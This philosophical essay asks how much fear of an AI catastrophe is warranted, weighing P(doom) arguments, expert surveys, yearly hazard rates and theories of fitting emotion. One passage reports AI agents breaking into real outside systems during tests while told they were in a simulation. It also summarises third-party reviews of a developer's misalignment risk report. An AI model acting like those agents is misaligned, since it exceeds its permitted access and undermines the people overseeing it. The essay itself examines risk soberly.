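Small changes to the inputs matter so much because they compound. When all four chances are equal, P(doom) is that chance to the fourth power. If somebody moves from 0.5 to 0.6 on every story, her P(doom) more than doubles, from 6% to 13%. The pessimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so the pessimist's P(doom) is 9⁴, or 6,561, times as high. Errors would partly cancel if people were too gloomy about one story and too cheerful about another, but a gloomy person is likely to be gloomy about all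 four.

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonably confident, given the problems with every story. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that extremely powerful AI will one day exist can keep P(doom) below 5% only by being more than 90% confident that alignment or oversight will work.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list may be incomplete. For example, there might be many superhuman AI systems, and the friendly ones might restrain the dangerous ones. In their responses to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a possible fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, though they doubt the bound is far too high. A fifth story with a 50% chance of working would cut the moderate optimist's 6% to 3%.

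Dung's objection also exposes a problem with the moderate optimist's 6% estimate. If 0.5 only means "no idea", then P(doom) depends mostly on how many stories someone divides the possibilities into. Two stories at 0.5 give 25%, and eight give 0.4%. Only someone with a reason for each 0.5 has grounds to take the 6% seriously.

Cappelen and colleagues also have in mind a period of a few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as doom. Somebody could accept their whole calculation and still think that the pharmacist's son will almost certainly be all right.

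### What experts estimate

The largest survey of researchers dates from 2023, before most of the systems people now use were released. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority with much higher estimates pulled the average up to 16%. They asked a second group for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%.

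Those two medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were large, and the most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control made it easier to imagine. A third group considered only the next 100 years, and their median was 5%, the same as for the group with no time limit. Across these questions and a more general one about the effects of advanced AI, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

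Newer panels have not produced a firmer figure. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted that AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, but that is a forecast of its importance, not its danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus had a mean estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Before a public event at Harvard, researchers asked the audience a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and the median answer fell between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend an event about AI and extinction aren't typical of the wider public, so their answers are weak evidence about the risk, though they do show how much an estimate can depend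 on who is asked.

Individual estimates vary even more. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026) reports that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 50%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has said 10 to 20% over a few decades, and admits this is a gut feeling. Hubinger said, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99%, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks the probability is effectively zero.

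These people are not all estimating the same thing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", from 2023, could include many outcomes short of extinction. So could Amodei's 10 to 25%, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes as the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". A newspaper that lists these figures beside Hubinger's makes the experts seem to agree more than they do.

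Experts may disagree about AI risk partly because they have read different things. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety, even if they are skilled at machine learning. Experts also tend to fall into two camps, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people can't. If somebody gives a low estimate of the risk without knowing the arguments, that is some reason to discount it. But people who have studied the arguments closely may have done so because they were already worried, which is some reason to discount their high estimates too.

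### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to inform policy, because there are no past cases to count and no well-tested theory from which to calculate a probability. The estimates are therefore personal judgements expressed as numbers, though a decimal point can make them look like measurements.

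There is good evidence for their view. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the same AI risk were almost a million times lower when they first saw example odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers' estimates are probably more stable than that, but they also shift. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their median date for machines that could do everything better than people moved from 2060 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was, by 2040, to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical problems. A quarter of them said 81% and another quarter said only 30%. As Grace and colleagues observe of their own survey, when answers differ this widely, only some can be close to the truth.

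A government that won't put a number on the risk still has to decide whether to make companies test their models before release. If it requires nothing, it is acting as if the risk were small, and it has no better evidence for that than for any other estimate. Grace and colleagues similarly say that everyone has to rely on educated guesses, and that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make them. A government that shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts can look for measures that would be worth having across a wide range of probabilities.

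The pharmacist doesn't have to set policy, and she can be afraid without settling on a probability. If the experts can't tell whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%, she has no good reason to be sure of Hubinger's 10%, nor does her brother to be sure of zero. Uncertainty alone wouldn't justify her fear, or she would also have to worry if a stranger made up odds of her house turning to glass. But the estimates of AI risk are backed by an argument that critics have weakened without refuting, and by some evidence from AI systems.

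### Evidence from current models

In 2026, AI agents from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, broke into real outside systems during tests. In the cases that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes, the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. These break-ins weaken Pinker's reply, because the developers had strong commercial reasons to contain their systems and failed to. They are not evidence that AI systems want to rule the world.

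METR has examined the risk more directly. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that people don't share. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

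A second METR team had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

If current models are safe because of what they can't yet do, their safety is little evidence that their successors will be safe, and the METR investigation found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to a RAND Corporation analysis, AI could threaten extinction only if it had four separate abilities, and the threat would develop slowly enough for people to respond. Faster progress doesn't refute that judgement, which was about how a catastrophe would unfold, but it does leave less time to prepare a response.

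### What a reasonable person could believe

On this evidence, a reasonable person could put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century anywhere from about 0.1% to about 50%. The survival stories show how ordinary disagreements can produce such a wide range. Someone who gives each story an 82% chance of holding for this century ends up near 0.1%, while someone who gives each one a 16% chance ends up near 50%.

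Estimates at the extremes are harder to defend. Someone who accepts Yampolskiy's 99% has to give each story only about a 1 in 400 chance of working, even though philosophers still disagree about nearly every step of the argument for catastrophe. An estimate of zero requires one story that is certain to work. Soares's figure is at the top of the range and covers only ten years, so a person who accepts it has to be confident both that dangerous systems will arrive soon and that every protection will fail. That is a lot to be confident of, although someone who expected very rapid progress could reach his figure without any obvious error.

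Some fear is warranted across the whole range. Even the lowest probability in it equals the chance of losing in the first version of Fritz's lottery, and the penalty is far worse. More importantly, nobody has evidence that would let the pharmacist simply believe a catastrophe won't happen, as the baseball fan could believe the sports reports. But a specialist who has worked through the arguments and found what looks to him like a decisive flaw may be as warranted in his calm as she is in her fear.

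The pharmacist's brother had a point about the news story. One researcher's opinion is weak evidence, and Hubinger has no record of successful predictions about extinction. But he works on the problem, and his estimate is not unusual. More than a third of the researchers in the 2023 survey also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, though without his ten-year limit. The pharmacist therefore had some reason to be afraid when she put down her phone at lunch. She would still have some reason after reading the sceptics and METR's reviews, but she would also know that the fear concerns systems nobody has built yet.

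## How strong should the fear be, and what distorts it?

Any estimate between 0.1% and 50% gives the pharmacist reason for some fear. Her brother could accept that and still think she is too afraid. To judge whether her fear is proportionate, we need to know what makes a fear strong.

### What makes a fear too strong

Mason argues in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* that a fear can be too strong even when the frightened person doesn't overestimate the danger. In one of Mason's cases, Tony's fear correctly represents something as mildly dangerous, but he still overreacts, since he can think of nothing else and is desperate to get away. Similarly, Sophie makes a minor social blunder and says she can never show her face again. A friend who tells her that it wasn't that embarrassing is objecting largely to how much she dwells on it and what she wants to do about it.

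Psychologists use the term "control precedence" for the way an emotional urge takes priority over whatever else a person is doing. If a woman reading a book sees a large dog bounding towards her, fear stops her reading, readies her muscles and keeps her attention on the dog. According to Mason, a fear is fitting only if it represents the danger accurately and the right kind of reasons support the urge to get to safety, such as the dog's size, its aggression and its ability to reach her.

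D'Arms and Jacobson see less of a division here. They think an emotion as a whole appraises its object, so a fear that grips someone more tightly may simply represent the danger as greater. Mason replies that an offence can lose its grip on people after ten years even though they still think it exactly as serious. If that is right, the strength of a person's urge can be wrong even when their view of the danger is correct. The pharmacist could have a sensible view of AI risk and still be too afraid if she can't fill a prescription without thinking about it.

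### A fear nobody could feel

A rule that fear should be proportional to the probability of a harm multiplied by its size can't help someone decide whether to fear AI less, because by that rule everyone's fear of AI is far too weak. A bear with a 50% chance of killing a hiker represents half an expected death. An AI catastrophe with a 0.1% chance of killing all 8.1 billion people represents 8.1 million expected deaths. That probability is at the bottom of the reasonable range, yet someone who accepts it would have to fear AI about 16 million times as much as the hiker fears the bear, which nobody can do.

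There may be a limit to how much fear a catastrophe can warrant. Andersson and Green Werkmäster (2020), in *How Valuable Is It?*, discuss a similar problem about admiration and love. If God or humanity had infinite value, it might seem that we ought to admire them with infinite intensity, which is impossible. They reply that infinite value might call only for the greatest possible intensity. By the same reasoning, the worst imaginable catastrophe would call for no more than the strongest fear a person can feel.

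The ceiling removes the impossible demand, but it still has an absurd consequence. If one certain death calls for maximal fear, and fear rises in proportion to expected deaths until it reaches that maximum, then a 1 in 8.1 billion chance of everyone dying also calls for maximal fear, since it too amounts to one expected death. Everyone would have to be terrified of every far-fetched story about the end of the world. To avoid this, a defender of the ceiling has to say that fear should rise more and more slowly as the harm grows, and specify how slowly.

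Proportionality might instead be only comparative, so that the pharmacist would have to fear greater dangers more than smaller ones, but no particular amount of fear would be correct. This would parallel a view many philosophers hold about value, that one thing is better than another if and only if it is fitting to prefer it. But a man who feared everything a hundred times too much could still meet the comparative standard. As Andersson and Green Werkmäster point out about preference, knowing that one thing is better than another doesn't tell us whether both are good or both are bad. The comparative standard also gives the wrong result for the hiker, who would have to be more afraid of AI than of the bear in front of him.

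A more promising reply is that fear should track harm to what the frightened person cares about. Pál-Wallin (2025), in *Affective Engagement*, argues that emotions express a person's cares and commitments, so whether an emotion fits depends on whose it is. Achs and Na'aman defend a related claim in *The Subtleties of Fit*. In one of their examples, Basil is the best candidate for a job, so it is preferable that he get it, but it wouldn't be fitting for Lily to prefer this because her good friend Iris is competing with him. The pharmacist's son matters to her in a way that a stranger's son doesn't, and her fear can reflect that.

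This reply works only if caring doesn't add up person by person. If it did, and the pharmacist cared about each stranger only a millionth as much as she cares about herself, 8.1 billion strangers would together matter 8,100 times as much to her as she does. But caring probably doesn't add up this way. People care about their town or about humanity as a whole, without multiplying by the number of inhabitants. If so, everyone's death is much worse for the pharmacist than her own, but not billions of times worse. The drawback is that a man who cares only about himself then has no reason to fear a catastrophe more than his own death. Other people can still criticise him for what he cares about, but not for how strong his fear is.

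How much fear is warranted also depends on how soon the harm could come. Achs and Na'aman quote D'Arms and Jacobson's remark that fear of a tiger is appropriate only when the tiger is nearby and on the loose, and not while you sit reading an article about it. The hiker's bear may kill him within a minute. An AI catastrophe with the same overall probability, spread over decades, gives much less reason for the kind of fear that makes a person stop what they are doing. It therefore helps to put two dangers on the same timescale before comparing them.

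### Comparing yearly risks

If somebody puts the probability of a catastrophe at P over the next T years, and the danger is the same throughout, the hazard rate is:

h = −ln(1 − P) / T

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For 10% in ten years, ln(0.9) is about −0.105, so h is 0.105 divided by 10, or about 1.05% a year. This is slightly more than the 1% from simple division, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before it. The table gives h for some of the estimates in the previous section, taking "this century" to mean the next 74 years.

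| Estimate | Period | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, the bottom of the reasonable range | 74 years | 0.0014% |
| 5%, the 2023 survey's median for the next century | 100 years | 0.05% |
| 50%, the top of the reasonable range | 74 years | 0.94% |
| 10%, from Hubinger | 10 years | 1.05% |
| 50%, from Soares | 10 years | 6.9% |

Hubinger and Soares said "above", so their rates are minimums. Converting the estimates to yearly rates changes their order. A 50% chance of catastrophe this century sounds far more frightening than Hubinger's 10%, but it implies a slightly lower risk each year.

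We can compare these rates with a person's ordinary risk of death. An official life table gives the probability, at each age, of dying before the next birthday. Suppose the pharmacist's is 0.2%. Hubinger's rate is then about five times her risk from all other causes combined. The survey's rate is about a quarter of that risk, and the lowest of these rates is less than a hundredth of it. Her son's ordinary risk would be lower than hers, so the same AI risk would make up a larger share of his total. For a man of ninety, it would be a small share on any of these estimates except perhaps Soares's.

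She can also find the age in the life table at which the ordinary risk of death is about 1% a year, and consider how much people of that age reasonably fear dying soon. Most of them aren't terrified. They may sometimes think about death, see a doctor and make a will, and few of their friends would say they fear it too little. If she accepts Hubinger's estimate, this is a fair guide to how much she should fear for her own life, but not to the rest of what she fears. An AI catastrophe, unlike a fatal heart attack, might also kill a person's children and destroy their town, so greater fear can be warranted. The table also has no equivalent of permanent disempowerment, which the 2023 survey included but Hubinger's remark about killing and Soares's about extinction leave out.

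The calculation's weakest assumption is that the hazard rate is constant. Hubinger himself rates the risk from existing models as low. If the whole 10% risk fell in the second five years, the rate would be zero until then and about 2.1% per year afterwards. A person who believes this should be less afraid now than the table suggests, and should expect to become more afraid as the dangerous period approaches. Even at a constant 1.05% per year, the chance of a catastrophe on any one day is only about 1 in 35,000.

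The life table is also better supported than the AI estimates. Andersson and Green Werkmäster distinguish how intense an attitude our reasons support from how firmly they support it. Counted deaths give the pharmacist very firm support for a mild fear of heart disease, while Hubinger's judgement gives her much less firm support for a stronger fear of AI. She could therefore be right to fear AI more than heart disease this year, and also right to expect new evidence to change her fear of AI more.

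### Charismatic threats

All this assumes that the pharmacist's fear responds to the estimates, but much of it may come from elsewhere. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) apply the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma to threats. Weber used the term for people whom others treat as having exceptional or even supernatural powers. Agar and Vilaça's main example of a charismatic threat is Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Conservationists face a similar problem with animals, because the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat.

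To separate good reasons for worry from charisma, Agar and Vilaça distinguish two kinds of cause that can change how much people worry about a threat. Intrinsic causes are new evidence about the threat, and extrinsic causes are everything else. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a mutated *Cordyceps* fungus infects people and destroys civilisation, is an extrinsic cause. It is frightening, but no known *Cordyceps* species infects any mammal. A careful paper documenting infections in mice would be an intrinsic cause and would give viewers a reason to worry more.

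Holiday insurance is another of their examples. After seeing a popular film about terrorists who abduct tourists, travellers might pay for cover that includes a rescue team of mercenaries, even when visiting a country with no history of terrorism, though the film hasn't changed what the cover is worth.

Agar and Vilaça think that ChatGPT's success justified a little more worry about superintelligent AI, and that films account for some of the rest. They conclude that people tend to worry about it too much, at the expense of duller threats such as climate change. But they deliberately don't estimate how much worry the evidence supports, and without an estimate nobody can tell whether films have pushed people's worry above the right level or closer to it. They accept that *The Day After Tomorrow* may have brought public concern about climate change closer to the level the danger warrants, even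 though it showed climate change causing a sudden ice age, which climate scientists don't take seriously.

Films can also make people worry less. A danger that resembles a famous film is easier to picture but also easier to dismiss as fiction. Carlsmith, whose risk estimate appears in the previous section, recalls in a 2023 essay that when a researcher first told him about the risk in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. According to New Humanist, many people who are pessimistic about AI now use podcasts, debate shows and YouTube to make such "sci-fi risks" feel more tangible. They give their audience an intrinsic cause for worry when they present arguments or test results, but only an extrinsic one when they just make the danger easier to picture, even if their warnings are true.

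### What readers learn from a viral resignation

Real events usually mix the two kinds of cause. Suppose a researcher quits an AI company and warns publicly that AI could kill everyone, as one did in September 2026, and millions of people read about it. Some of what they read is evidence, because someone who has seen the company from inside was worried enough to give up a good job, and that is harder to fake than sounding worried in an interview. If the researcher also describes a failed test or a safety rule that managers ignored, that is more evidence, and readers can judge it without trusting the researcher's opinion about extinction.

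How much the resignation itself should move them depends on how surprising it was. Carlsmith lists experts quitting their jobs among the things that can justify more worry if they are unexpected. But large AI companies employ many people who worry about AI, and one of them might well resign even if the danger were small. Imagine a reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. She thinks that a resignation like this was 90% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 60% likely if it isn't. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives:

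(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7.3%

Her estimate should rise by about half. Those likelihoods are invented, and a reader astonished by the news could reasonably raise her estimate further. Either way, she should raise it only once, because seeing the story in ten places still tells her of only one resignation. The number of shares and the researcher's sad photograph are extrinsic causes. So is the talk at work, unless some of her colleagues know something she doesn't. She should also remember that researchers who look at the same evidence and calmly stay in their jobs rarely make the news.

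### Probability, scale and vividness

Even without films or news, people often respond to the thought of a bad outcome without much regard for how likely it is, an error psychologists call neglect of probability. The essay *Scope Insensitivity* cites a study of what people would pay to avoid an alleged risk from chlorinated drinking water. When researchers raised the risk from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, a factor of about 600, the amount people would pay rose only from $3.78 to $15.23, a factor of four.

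Household budgets are limited, so we shouldn't expect people to pay 600 times as much, but most households could afford more than $15 to avoid a serious risk of death. On the same scale, Hubinger's estimate is about 10.5 deaths a year per 1,000 people, roughly twenty times the survey's yearly rate. If fear responds to risk as these payments do, someone who moves from the survey's rate to Hubinger's may feel only slightly more afraid. The pharmacist could then feel almost the same fear at a low estimate, where it would be too strong, as at a high one, where it would be too weak.

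The size of a harm has a similarly weak effect. Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* describes an experiment in which some participants read a brief summary of a news article and predicted how sad the whole article would make them. Those who read about 10,000 deaths predicted more sadness than those who read about five. Other participants read the full articles and reported how sad they were. Among them, those who read about 10,000 deaths were no sadder than those who read about five.

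This experiment measured sadness about deaths that had already happened, and fear may work differently. But its result fits a more general account in *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004). In that account, people who value something by feeling are much less sensitive to its quantity than people who value it by calculation, for whom each increase adds about as much as the last. *Scope Insensitivity* also mentions evidence that people perceive numbers of deaths on a roughly logarithmic scale. On such a scale, the step from one death to ten feels as large as the step from 810 million deaths to 8.1 billion.

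Someone who hears that AI might kill everyone may therefore feel about as frightened as if it might kill a few hundred people. Her fear needn't be tens of millions of times too weak, since fear that reflects what she cares about needn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. But if she were no more afraid of an AI catastrophe than of an equally likely plane crash that would kill only strangers, she would be overlooking the difference that matters most to her, that the catastrophe would kill her son.

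Vivid descriptions can raise both fear and the risk estimates behind it. That is probably why the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave higher estimates when the question mentioned losing control of AI.

A danger that is hard to picture has the opposite effect. Carlsmith writes that nuclear war made him think of flames and charred cities, and biological weapons of hazmat suits and body bags. When he tried to imagine an AI catastrophe, he could come up with only a vague image of microscopic robots. Someone in the office kitchen suggested "whirling knives" when he asked how to picture AI killing them all.

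### Accepting the estimate and feeling nothing

Some of Carlsmith's colleagues studied the end of humanity for a living but did not seem frightened by it. He says they were convinced intellectually but not at a gut level. They may feel too little fear, just as the pharmacist may feel too much. But some philosophers doubt that feeling nothing can be a mistake, because an absent emotion has no object and so there seems to be nothing for it to misrepresent.

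Fritz (2023), in *Unfitting Absent Emotion*, describes a man who hears on the news that a hurricane is about to destroy his hometown, probably killing many of his friends and relatives. If he felt only a twinge of fear, his response would be too weak, and it would be strange to say that he could correct this by feeling no fear at all. Fritz compares that idea to a rule for belief on which someone whose evidence supports 80% confidence becomes less rational as her confidence falls towards zero, then suddenly becomes rational when it reaches zero.

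So a researcher who accepts Hubinger's 10%, thinks about it carefully and feels nothing has an emotional response that doesn't fit what he believes. But he may not be at fault. Fritz thinks people constantly fail to feel emotions that would be fitting. Within a few seconds, a driver might hear about an unjust law on the radio, pass a dead animal and notice the lovely weather, and respond only to the weather. Her lack of indignation about the law is unfitting, but she may be entirely blameless. Fritz also allows that the same news could call for less fear from one person than from another.

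A researcher who says there is a 10% chance that everyone will die within a decade, but neither feels nor acts as if that were true, may not really believe the number. Carlsmith used to give this explanation a lot of weight, and still thinks people in this position should stop and wonder. He now treats the lack of fear as weaker evidence because of how people respond to their own deaths. Everyone knows they will die, but many are shocked when a doctor shows them a scan and gives them months to live, so their earlier calm was not good evidence that they wouldn't die.

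### Fears that a person can see coming

The patient with the scan has learned how soon he will die, but part of his shock comes from the fact that he will die at all, which he has always known. Carlsmith thinks many people will go through something similar with AI. They say that more capable systems are on the way, but they aren't very worried. When an impressive system arrives, as they predicted, they become much more worried. If they expected it, they should have been more worried already.

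His example uses GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose you think it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". You would put the chance of doom at 50% if it were and at 10% if it weren't. Your overall estimate should be:

(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 42%

But while GPT-6 is far away, you might think that even a scary-smart version would mean only a 20% chance of doom. Your overall estimate is then 18%. When that version arrives and you see what it does, your estimate jumps to 50%, although nothing unexpected has happened. The 20% and the 50% are estimates for the same situation, so they can't both be right.

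Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. In a report on AI risk, he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build the relevant systems by then at 65%, which implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems existed. When he imagined standing in front of machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

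A rational person can still expect to change her mind in a particular direction. Carlsmith describes passengers on a river boat who think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that it will kill them if it is there. They therefore put their risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will soon see a sign saying so. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. They can rationally expect this small rise because it is balanced by the 20% chance that they will see the sign and their estimate will fall to zero.

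Your present estimate of the risk should equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. So the chance that your estimate will ever grow by a factor of x can't be more than 1/x. If the pharmacist's brother puts the risk at 0.1%, he should be at least 99% sure that no future evidence will bring him to 10%. If he suspects that one alarming demonstration would bring him there, and that he has a fair chance of seeing one, 0.1% is too low for him now.

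This rule is about estimates, but the pharmacist can also use it to check her fear. She can imagine next year's AI systems and ask how afraid she would be if they were as capable as she expects. If the answer is "much more than today", either her present fear is too weak or her future fear will be too strong. She can't tell which from the rule alone. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more, but he makes an exception for phobias. A man who is afraid of flying knows that once he is in his seat, he will think a crash far more likely. He shouldn't raise his estimate in advance, because being on the plane will teach him nothing about how safe it is.

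Nobody should keep a bad estimate for the sake of consistency either. Carlsmith imagines someone who puts the probability that the next American president will be a potato at one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later at one in 10⁴⁰. She has raised her estimate by a factor of ten billion without learning anything, but this isn't unreasonable, because she never thought carefully about the first number. If the brother came up with 0.1% in the middle of an argument with his sister, he can say that he was wrong.

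## Is it wise or right to feel a fear that fits?

A fear can have the right object and the right strength and still be bad to feel. The man in the burning house had good reason to be afraid, but his panic sent him through the wrong door. His case looks like bad luck, but Fritz argues that with anxiety the problem is almost unavoidable, because almost everyone must feel either less anxiety than is fitting or more than is good for them.

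### More anxiety than anyone should feel

His argument starts from the Simple View, on which anxiety fits any bad outcome that a person's evidence leaves open. Anyone can think of hundreds of such outcomes. You might get cancer, your country might go to war next year, a thief might steal your identity, or someone you love might lose their job in a recession. Other unpleasant emotions require more than a possibility. Grief fits only once you have learned of a loss, and indignation only once you have learned of an injustice.

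Fritz then claims that when an emotion fits, a person who doesn't feel it falls short. Many readers will resist this premise, because some rules permit things without requiring them. A restaurant that lets customers smoke on the patio doesn't require them to smoke, whereas tax law requires some people to file a return. If fit works like the patio rule, the pharmacist may be anxious about AI but doesn't have to be, while if it works like tax law, staying calm is a kind of failure.

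The natural objection is that requiring us to feel every fitting emotion would demand far too much. Nobody could feel every fitting anxiety, let alone every fitting delight, envy and amusement. The philosopher Daniel Whiting calls this the argument from excess and uses it to argue that we may respond to beautiful things but don't have to.

Fritz replies that a standard that only gave permission would forbid nothing, not even glee at a good friend's injury. His opponent therefore has to say that fit forbids some emotions but never requires any. Yet a fear can be too weak, like a mere twinge at the news of the hurricane, and feeling nothing at all can't be the remedy. If the opponent insists that no anxiety is ever too weak, then the faintest anxiety fits even the greatest danger, and it becomes hard to explain why the most intense anxiety doesn't fit even the smallest danger.

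As for the excess itself, he points out that we often judge people and things by standards none of them meet, such as whether someone's degrees of confidence are perfectly consistent or whether a sculpture exactly resembles its model.

The comparison helps Fritz, but it also makes his conclusion milder than it sounds. We don't blame a sculptor for making a nose a millimetre too long. "Demand" suggests an obligation, but here it implies only that a calm person's feelings don't match her situation. The premise is hard to deny in that sense, and Fritz's conflict requires only that sense. He hasn't shown that anyone does wrong by failing to worry about identity theft.

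The other half of the argument is that feeling all the anxiety that fits would be bad for you. Anxiety is unpleasant, so it is worth having only if it brings some benefit. It often does. Worrying about the stove makes you go back and check it, and someone who worries about a stock market crash can't prevent one but can spread her investments. With most of the bad possibilities we hear about, though, there is nothing useful to do. Worrying about a hostage crisis on the television news might conceivably lead you to the perfect words to end it. Fritz compares this to the chance that a stranger on the subway will give you a lot of money because you look sad, which is no reason to be sad.

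A painful emotion does not seem worth feeling simply because it fits the world. Imagine someone who has just finished a book about historical atrocities and could distract himself from his sadness with no ill effects later. He would still know everything he had learned, and it is hard to believe that he would be better off staying sad. Being a good person does not seem to require all the anxiety that fits, either. If somebody injected you with a drug that removed all anxiety while you waited for news of a loved one's operation, you would not become a worse person, because you would care as much as you did before. Charlie Kurth replies that people with no anxiety at all in their lives might be unable to care properly about others. Even if he is right, that only supports feeling some anxiety, far less than all that fits.

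### Ways to reduce the demand

Fritz considers four changes to his view that might remove the conflict. One is that only the things a person attends to call for an emotion, so the pharmacist's calm about AI was not a failing before she opened the news story. Oddly, this would let a self-centred man escape any call for indignation about racial injustice by ignoring it. Even if we accept that result, a single evening's news draws attention to too many frightening possibilities for anyone to feel afraid of them all.

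Or perhaps anxiety is called for only when an outcome is bad enough and likely enough. The threshold would have to be low, because anxiety seems called for even over the dangerous toy, where the chance of injury is only 5%. Many harms in the news are both worse and more probable, so they would meet the threshold too.

A subtler proposal draws on Oded Na'aman's view that an emotion such as grief can fittingly fade although nothing about its object has changed. If anxiety fades in the same way, most people might already have felt most of the anxiety their situation calls for. Fritz tests this with a case in which you learn at 8 a.m. that someone you love will have surgery and that you will hear the result one minute after midnight. It seems fitting to be more anxious at midnight than at noon. This is a good reply about surgery, but it depends on the result being due at a known time, and there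 is no set time at which we will learn whether AI is safe. Anxiety about AI might therefore fittingly fade between one piece of news and the next, so Na'aman's idea applies better to fear of AI than to fear about surgery.

The last proposal, that anxiety fits only when it can help someone decide what to do, is the only one that would remove the conflict entirely, but the surgery and toy examples already count against it.

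So the pharmacist can accept that an AI catastrophe is a real possibility and that fear of it fits, and still have good reason to stop reading about it at nine in the evening. Like the man with the book about atrocities, she would keep her beliefs but stop dwelling on them. Her brother can encourage her to stop without pretending that the danger is imaginary.

How much fear is prudent depends on what the fear can achieve. An engineer who tests AI models may work better if she is a little anxious, since anxious people look harder for what could go wrong. The pharmacist can vote and write to her representative, and an hour of worry may be enough for both. Fritz doesn't say whether fit or prudence should take priority when they conflict. He mentions a view on which fit has no real authority, so prudence always takes priority, and others on which people have to weigh the two. Prudence in his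 sense covers only a person's own good, so a fear that is bad for the pharmacist might still be right to feel if it led her to protect other people.

### A duty to be afraid

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people have a duty to fear for future generations. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979 and influenced Germany's Green movement, he argued that modern technology lets us ruin the lives of people we will never meet. He worried less about nuclear war than about the slow exhaustion and pollution of the planet. He thought that nobody acts on a moral judgement without some feeling behind it, and that we have little natural feeling for people who don't exist yet. He concluded that we ought to stir up the fear ourselves by imagining what could happen to them.

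Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, distinguishes three ordinary things we might mean by saying that people ought to feel a fear: that the fear fits, that it would be useful, or that a good person would feel it. Jonas believed all three. But Ferguson argues that none of them captures Jonas's claim that people should summon up the fear, or Greta Thunberg's "I want you to panic." Both are demands to feel an emotion, which goes further than judging the emotion favourably.

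The obvious problem with such a demand is that people can't feel things at will, and it makes little sense to demand what they can't do. Ferguson finds an answer in Aristotle, who thought that fear comes from imagining a future harm and that imagination is partly up to us. A driver who once nearly crashed at a junction can deliberately picture the near miss whenever she returns to the junction. She may not feel real fear, but she will probably drive more carefully. On this reading, Jonas is asking people to imagine future harms, which they can do.

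The demand can also come from other people. If a friend says that everyone at work is angry about the conditions and you should be too, she has given you a reason to reconsider your own calm, though you may conclude that she is wrong.

Ferguson is persuasive about what Jonas demands, but less so in claiming that the demand has a justification of its own. If someone asks why she should picture the ruin of future generations, the natural answers are that she is overlooking a real danger, that she won't act unless she does, or that it would be callous not to. These reasons for the exercise again appeal to fit, usefulness and virtue. Ferguson comes close to granting this when he says that such a demand gives people reason to examine their emotions by those same standards.

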